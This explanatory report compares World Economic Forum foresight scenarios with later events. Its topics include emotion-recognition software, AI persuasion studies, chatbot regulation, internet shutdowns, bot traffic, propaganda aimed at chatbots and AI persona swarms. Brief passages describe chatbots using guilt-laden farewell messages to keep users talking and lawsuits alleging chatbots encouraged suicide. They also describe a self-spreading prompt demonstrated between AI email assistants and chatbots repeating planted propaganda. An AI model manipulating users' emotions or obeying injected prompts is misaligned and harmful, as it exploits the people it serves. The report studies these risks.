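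Democracies have also experimented with such software. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a trial from 2016 to 2019 in which an animated border guard questioned travellers and software searched their faces for signs of lying. In an early test on about thirty people, it was right roughly three-quarters of the time. If it erred equally often on honest and lying travellers, it would wrongly suspect about one honest traveller in four. In Britain, Network Rail, the public body that runs the railway infrastructure, tested Amazon software that estimated passengers' age, gender and emotions, according to documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

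None of these examples shows that the software could read feelings reliably, and none involves a government using it to stir up anger. But the software may not need to be very accurate to help a government control people. A detainee who believes a camera can see fear may be intimidated even if it can't, and an officer can use a false reading as a pretext.

In "Digital Panopticon", the Forum treats affective computing as one of many biometric tools that could make people fully visible and traceable, which would help authoritarian governments and make democracy more difficult. It recommends strong accountability for the governments and companies that use these tools, but expects global rules to be difficult to achieve.

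### Research and public education

The Forum proposed four remedies for emotional manipulation: research, mandatory standards, a right to opt out, and education for developers and the public. Research has progressed the most. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in all three Hackenburg studies, and Google DeepMind published some of its manipulation results alongside Gemini 3 Pro. The research still has large gaps. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, and researchers could not ethically try to radicalise participants.

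At least one study suggests that education can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be selective. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%, or two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

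Participants read the warning just before the conversation, though, and a manipulator would be unlikely to provide one. Suspicion can also protect false beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

### Mandatory standards and the courts

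Lawmakers have started on the Forum's second remedy, mostly by regulating products rather than research.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans in force since February 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm; bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Operators must say that a chatbot is AI if users could be misled, have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
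| China's proposed rules on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Providers must not manipulate users emotionally or obstruct them when they leave, and must remind them to pause after two hours |

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only above a high threshold of "significant harm". A chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking for another minute would probably not meet it, even if it does so to millions of people. The ban on emotion recognition covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a chatbot can still infer sadness from typed words. That ban also leaves out the state uses that worried the Forum. Police and border agencies may use emotion recognition as a "high-risk" application with extra duties. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December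 2027.

California's law deals more with disclosure and crises than with emotional pressure. Lawmakers dropped an earlier clause against unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but the law lets people sue if a violation injures them. China's draft comes closest to banning the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. However, it would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which would mean using more of the technology that the Forum feared.

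American courts may set their own standards. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of young users, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it. Law360 reports that the suit over the alleged murder plan in North Carolina accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a case can settle before a court tests them.

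A company that runs companion chatbots could also fail or be sold. The vignette omits the question of who would then own the records of feelings that people had confided to its chatbots.

### The missing right to opt out

Governments have tried opt-out rights less than any other remedy. Laws that require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, or to remind them to take a break, still leave users to accept the chatbot's emotional behaviour or give up the service. European data-protection law lets people object to some uses of their personal data, but it does not give them a right to a chatbot that ignores their mood. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to turn down its warmth, but only because OpenAI offers the setting.

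An effective right would have to cover how a chatbot behaves as well as what it senses, since the farewell messages worked without reading users' moods. Wei and colleagues recommend letting users inspect how a system adapts to their bodies and offering a mode that actually doesn't sense them. Users would need some way to check, because the headset in Wei and colleagues' experiment looked and felt the same whether or not the chatbot was receiving the wearer's heart rate.

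## A divided internet filled with automated content

In "Walled Off", the World Economic Forum imagined governments breaking the internet into national or regional "walled gardens". It thought damaging cyberattacks from abroad were the most likely trigger, but also listed protectionism, diverging regulation, censorship and governments' loss of power to online companies. Technological progress would slow, people would turn to illegal workarounds, and human-rights abuses would probably increase as international monitoring declined. Two years later, in "Wild Wide Web", the Forum added that countries might adopt different protocols, the technical rules computers use to exchange data. They might also pursue "cyber-sovereignty", or national or regional versions of the internet.

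Governments have since built such walls, most aggressively in Russia and Iran. But they have done so more in response to war and protest than to cyberattacks, and the networks behind the walls still use the same protocols as the rest of the internet.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

The Forum had already commissioned a paper that sorts these dangers into three types. In *Internet Fragmentation*, Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) define technical fragmentation as conditions in the underlying infrastructure that stop systems from fully exchanging data. Governmental fragmentation means policies that restrict how people use the internet to create, distribute or find information, such as blocking a news site. Commercial fragmentation means business practices with the same effect, such as a streaming company turning away viewers from certain countries.

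Fragmentation can be deliberate or accidental, deep or shallow, and it isn't always bad. Drake and colleagues count firewalls as technical fragmentation, though most companies would want to keep theirs. Drake (2017) later stressed that fragmentation is a matter of degree. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *'Splinternets'* (2022) adds that the internet has always consisted of thousands of separately run networks, so it would split only if those networks became incompatible.

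### Russia and Iran

During mobile shutdowns, Russia now lets phone users reach only the services on a government "whitelist", which includes state websites, Russian social networks, banks and online marketplaces, according to *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026). Most internet censorship relies instead on a blocklist, which lets people reach everything except what the state forbids. With a whitelist, the censor doesn't have to find each new foreign site, but somebody has to approve every service that people need. Kommersant (2026), a Russian business newspaper, reports that the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that the list, which had just over 900 services, had almost reached its technical limit.

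The authorities restricted mobile internet in central Moscow again from 27 to 29 October 2026, during two international summits. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. That count comes from Amnezia, which has an interest in the problem because it provides virtual private networks (VPNs), which help people get round blocks. Not every outage is a shutdown. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) describes one on 23 November whose cause was unknown.

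Russian officials say the shutdowns protect against Ukrainian drones. Critics reply that drones don't necessarily need mobile internet, and that some regional officials may just want to show the Kremlin that they are doing something. *Freedom on the Net 2026*, the yearly survey by the American non-profit Freedom House, describes a law from February that goes well beyond drones and lets the security service shut down the internet whenever the president issues a decree (Vesteinsson, 2026).

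Iran has gone further. Vesteinsson reports that the government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days in January 2026, while its forces killed thousands of people during protests. In February, as the United States and Israel attacked the country, the government began another shutdown that kept most Iranians offline for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown in the survey's 16 years. By May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages with access to the global internet. These cost five times as much as ordinary service, and buyers had to consent to surveillance. The packages gave privileged Iranians access that others in the country lacked, whereas "Walled Off" imagined divisions between countries.

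As the Forum predicted, people found workarounds. Iranians used VPNs and smuggled satellite terminals, while the government jammed the satellite signals. In Russia's Vologda region, a man told Pedler that he changed the name of his Wi-Fi network to pass messages to his mother. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has since argued that filtering weakens national security because it pushes so many people towards VPNs. The site also reports that Iran has restored access to its level before the latest restrictions. That level was already low. Radio Farda (2026) reports that Freedom House's score for Iran fell from 13 to 9 out of 100.

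The Forum recommended better cybersecurity and more dialogue between governments and technology companies. Such measures are poorly suited to these cases and would have done little for Iranians whose own government cut them off from the internet.

### Counting the shutdowns

The campaign group Access Now keeps the best-known global count of internet shutdowns. Its *When repression meets resistance* (2026) records 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict was the most common trigger, behind 125 of that year's shutdowns. The number of countries with shutdowns has risen from 28 in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026).

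The total is probably far too low. It includes only 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities, although Access Now cites emerging evidence of hundreds or thousands. Confirming 300 more would almost double the worldwide total. The total is also a poor measure of severity, because a block on one messaging app and a national blackout can each count as one shutdown.

Seventy of the internet shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave human-rights abuses. This fits the Forum's prediction, but the shutdowns may not have caused the abuses, since a government that plans to attack protesters also has reason to cut the internet. A shutdown can still hide abuses. The Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi says that during the blackout around the October 2025 election, she and others could get recordings of killings out only in small batches.

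Freedom House reports a 16th consecutive yearly decline in internet freedom. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries in its 2026 edition and improved in eight. In its *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), they worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. The share of countries where conditions worsened rose from 38% to 42%, but this comparison is unreliable because Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries in 2026.

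### Have the protocols split?

Access to the internet has split in Russia and Iran, but both countries still use the same protocols as the rest of the world. A Russian phone behind the whitelist has the same kind of address and follows the same rules for sending data as a phone in Paris, but its operator blocks most of the traffic. When the restriction ends, the phone can reach foreign sites again without new software.

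Some governments are also changing the network's layout. Since August 2025, Kyrgyzstan has required all internet providers to send their international traffic through one state-run company, ElKat. This makes it much easier to monitor the country's connections or cut them off, but the data still travels by the usual rules. In 2019, the Chinese company Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic protocol, at a United Nations agency, but it did not win approval.

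The clearest division between protocols comes from a shortage of addresses. IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, which is too few for the world's devices. Engineers designed IPv6 with 2¹²⁸, but a device that uses only one version cannot exchange data directly with a device that uses only the other, so networks have to run both or translate between them. Drake and colleagues list this as technical fragmentation, although most users never notice it.

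The Forum's worry about cyber-sovereignty has held up better than its worry about diverging protocols. A government can isolate people online without inventing a new internet, so shared protocols don't protect them.

### Democracies and AI services

Democratic governments also fragment the internet. EU Cyber Direct's *Internet fragmentation* argues that Europe promotes an open internet abroad while its own laws add to the fragmentation. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries in the Freedom House survey had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s led platforms to delete around five million accounts, though in one early survey 85% of children under 16 said they still used social media. Australia is also applying age checks to AI companions.

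Neither "Walled Off" nor "Wild Wide Web" anticipated that the AI services people can use would depend on where they live. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran. China blocks ChatGPT and makes its own providers register their public chatbots. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023, and in 2025 it ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A VPN may not get round such limits, because a company can also check a customer's phone number and payment card.

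Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, weaken these barriers and work during a blackout. But a downloaded model can carry its developer's censorship. People in different countries may therefore get different answers to the same question, even with perfect connections.

### What a day offline costs

The Forum's "Wild Wide Web" cites an estimate that a total internet shutdown costs a highly connected country 1.9% of its daily GDP and a poorly connected one 0.4%. An economy of $500 billion a year would lose roughly $26 million a day at the higher rate and $5.5 million at the lower one.

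The figures come from Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook paid for. Deloitte took published estimates of how much growing internet use adds to economic growth over several years, and used them to work out what a country would lose in a day without the internet. The two percentages are worked examples that depend on the countries Deloitte made up. Its example of a medium-connectivity country has a GDP of $25,000 a head and loses 1%. The average country in that group has a GDP of $16,500 a head but the same loss per person, or about 1.5%.

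Deloitte warns that its estimates may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, since people can, for example, make some purchases a day late. Campaigners left out this caution. The Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* says a highly connected country would lose "at least 1.9%".

For long or repeated shutdowns, the estimate is probably too low. It leaves out lost investment and business confidence, as well as social harms such as losing touch with family. At a constant 1.9% of daily GDP, an 88-day shutdown would cost the $500 billion economy about $2.3 billion, but Deloitte expects the effects to grow as a shutdown continues. An earlier estimate, Brookings' *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016), has similar gaps. It covers 81 shutdowns in 19 countries and excludes lost tax revenue and lost confidence.

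The bigger problem is that a total shutdown is a poor proxy for fragmentation. Under Russia's whitelist, banks and marketplaces are supposed to keep working. Deloitte puts the cost of halving internet speeds at only 0.15% of daily GDP, or about $2 million a day in the same economy. The Forum lists several other costs that permanent fragmentation would bring, including poorer use of cloud services and separate production lines for different markets, but gives no figure for any of them.

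### Weeds, crawlers and AI-written pages

In "A Tangled Web", the Forum suggested that AI's worst effect might come from "AI weeds", low-level algorithms that multiply until they choke the internet. Code that writes code could make their growth explosive. Nobody would take responsibility for them, as with plastic in the ocean, and AI would in effect crowd people out. Computer Weekly took this to mean that the weeds would use up the available bandwidth.

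Something like this has happened without AI. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and clogged parts of the internet as its copies searched for more computers to infect. Such a worm keeps spreading without any further decision by the person who released it. If it starts as N₀ copies and every copy makes new ones at a rate r, their number grows as N₀eʳᵗ until they run out of computers to infect.

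Most of today's automated traffic works differently. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages, for instance to train an AI model or help a chatbot answer a question. It doesn't copy itself onto the sites it visits. Its operator decides how many crawlers to run and how many pages each one requests, pays for the computers, and can switch the crawlers off. AI-written pages are even less like weeds, because text does nothing until somebody publishes it and a person or crawler reads it. AI now writes a lot of code, but that code generally runs only where people choose to run it. Self-spreading AI is still possible. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a prompt that could spread between AI email assistants in a test environment.

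Several organisations have tried to measure automated traffic and text, including the security company Imperva, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia), and the search-marketing companies Graphite and Ahrefs. Their figures below date from 2025, and the totals have probably risen since.

| Source | Finding | Method | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | Automated programs made up 51% of web traffic in 2024 | Traffic passing through its own network | Protection against bots |
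| Wikimedia | Bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic but about 35% of page views | Its own server records | Paid data access for large users |
| Graphite | About half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-written by late 2024 | An AI detector run on 65,000 pages from a public web archive | Search marketing |
| Ahrefs | 74% of new pages in April 2025 contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written | Its own detector, run on 900,000 pages | Search-marketing tools |

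Imperva's figure covers all kinds of bots, from search engine crawlers to programs that steal passwords, so it is a poor measure of AI. The two estimates of AI-written pages differ largely because Ahrefs counted pages with any AI text, while Graphite counted only articles that were mostly AI-written. Detectors also make mistakes, and Graphite's archive leaves out sites that block its crawler, which may include many with human writers. Graphite also found that AI-written articles rarely appeared in Google's results, which suggests that few people read them and that they crowd out little other content.

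Wikimedia's records are the best evidence that bots burden websites. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, so delivering them takes few resources. Crawlers go through obscure pages in bulk, and those have to come from its main data centres, which takes more. If bots account for 35% of views and 65% of resource-intensive requests, a bot's visit is roughly 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. The bandwidth Wikimedia used for image and video downloads also grew by 50% between January 2024 and early 2025, mostly because of automated programs.

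This is close to the neglected common resource that the Forum described, since AI companies get the data while Wikimedia's donors pay much of the bill. But the burden falls on particular websites, and the internet as a whole has not slowed drastically. The Forum thought governments might respond by walling off parts of the internet, but so far companies have done more of this. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of sites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for access. Cloudflare both reports on this traffic and sells the tools to block it. If many sites block crawlers or charge them, the internet will become more commercially fragmented.

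### Propaganda written for chatbots

"Wild Wide Web" has only a few lines on weaponised information, which is false or slanted content spread to harm or steer a population. The Forum called manipulation through fake news and deepfakes a well-known risk and noted that falsehoods were eroding trust in media and governments. It had human audiences in mind, but propagandists may now also write for chatbots, which could repeat their claims to people who would never visit their websites.

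The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, is the main network suspected of flooding the web with text to influence AI models. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, though its sites have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was successfully "grooming" AI models.

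Later research points instead to "data voids", or gaps in the available information. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references mostly appeared when reliable sources had written little about the subject. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, also pointed to such gaps in October 2025, after finding that 18% of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state.

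The percentages are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda. Its 33% figure shows that chatbots can fail when tested this way, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead ordinary users.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If propaganda has entered a model's training data, the developer needs to filter that data or retrain the model. If the chatbot finds the propaganda while searching the web, the developer can exclude unreliable sites or have the chatbot report that it found no good source. Researchers could help determine which explanation is right by asking the same questions with web search switched off. Even if the data-void explanation is right, the network isn't harmless, because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps, and a propagandist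 can invent a story precisely because nobody else has written about it.

### Swarms of AI personas

AI could also run the accounts that spread propaganda, as well as write the propaganda itself. In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues (2026) describe groups of AI personas that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular. The one-to-one persuasion experiments don't test this effect, which depends more on how many people seem to agree than on the quality of any single argument.

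The article forecasts a threat and calls for defences, but researchers and companies have so far observed less advanced campaigns. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The operator used Claude to write posts and to choose when each persona should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. This was an early form of central coordination, though people still designed the campaign. The report did not establish that the campaign changed anyone's opinion.

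AI has already helped ordinary propagandists publish more. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a website with links to Russia that had started using AI to rewrite articles. Its output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, and readers in an experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. Researchers can study such a website because its articles are public, but a successful swarm would look like many unconnected people. The lack of confirmed swarms is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.
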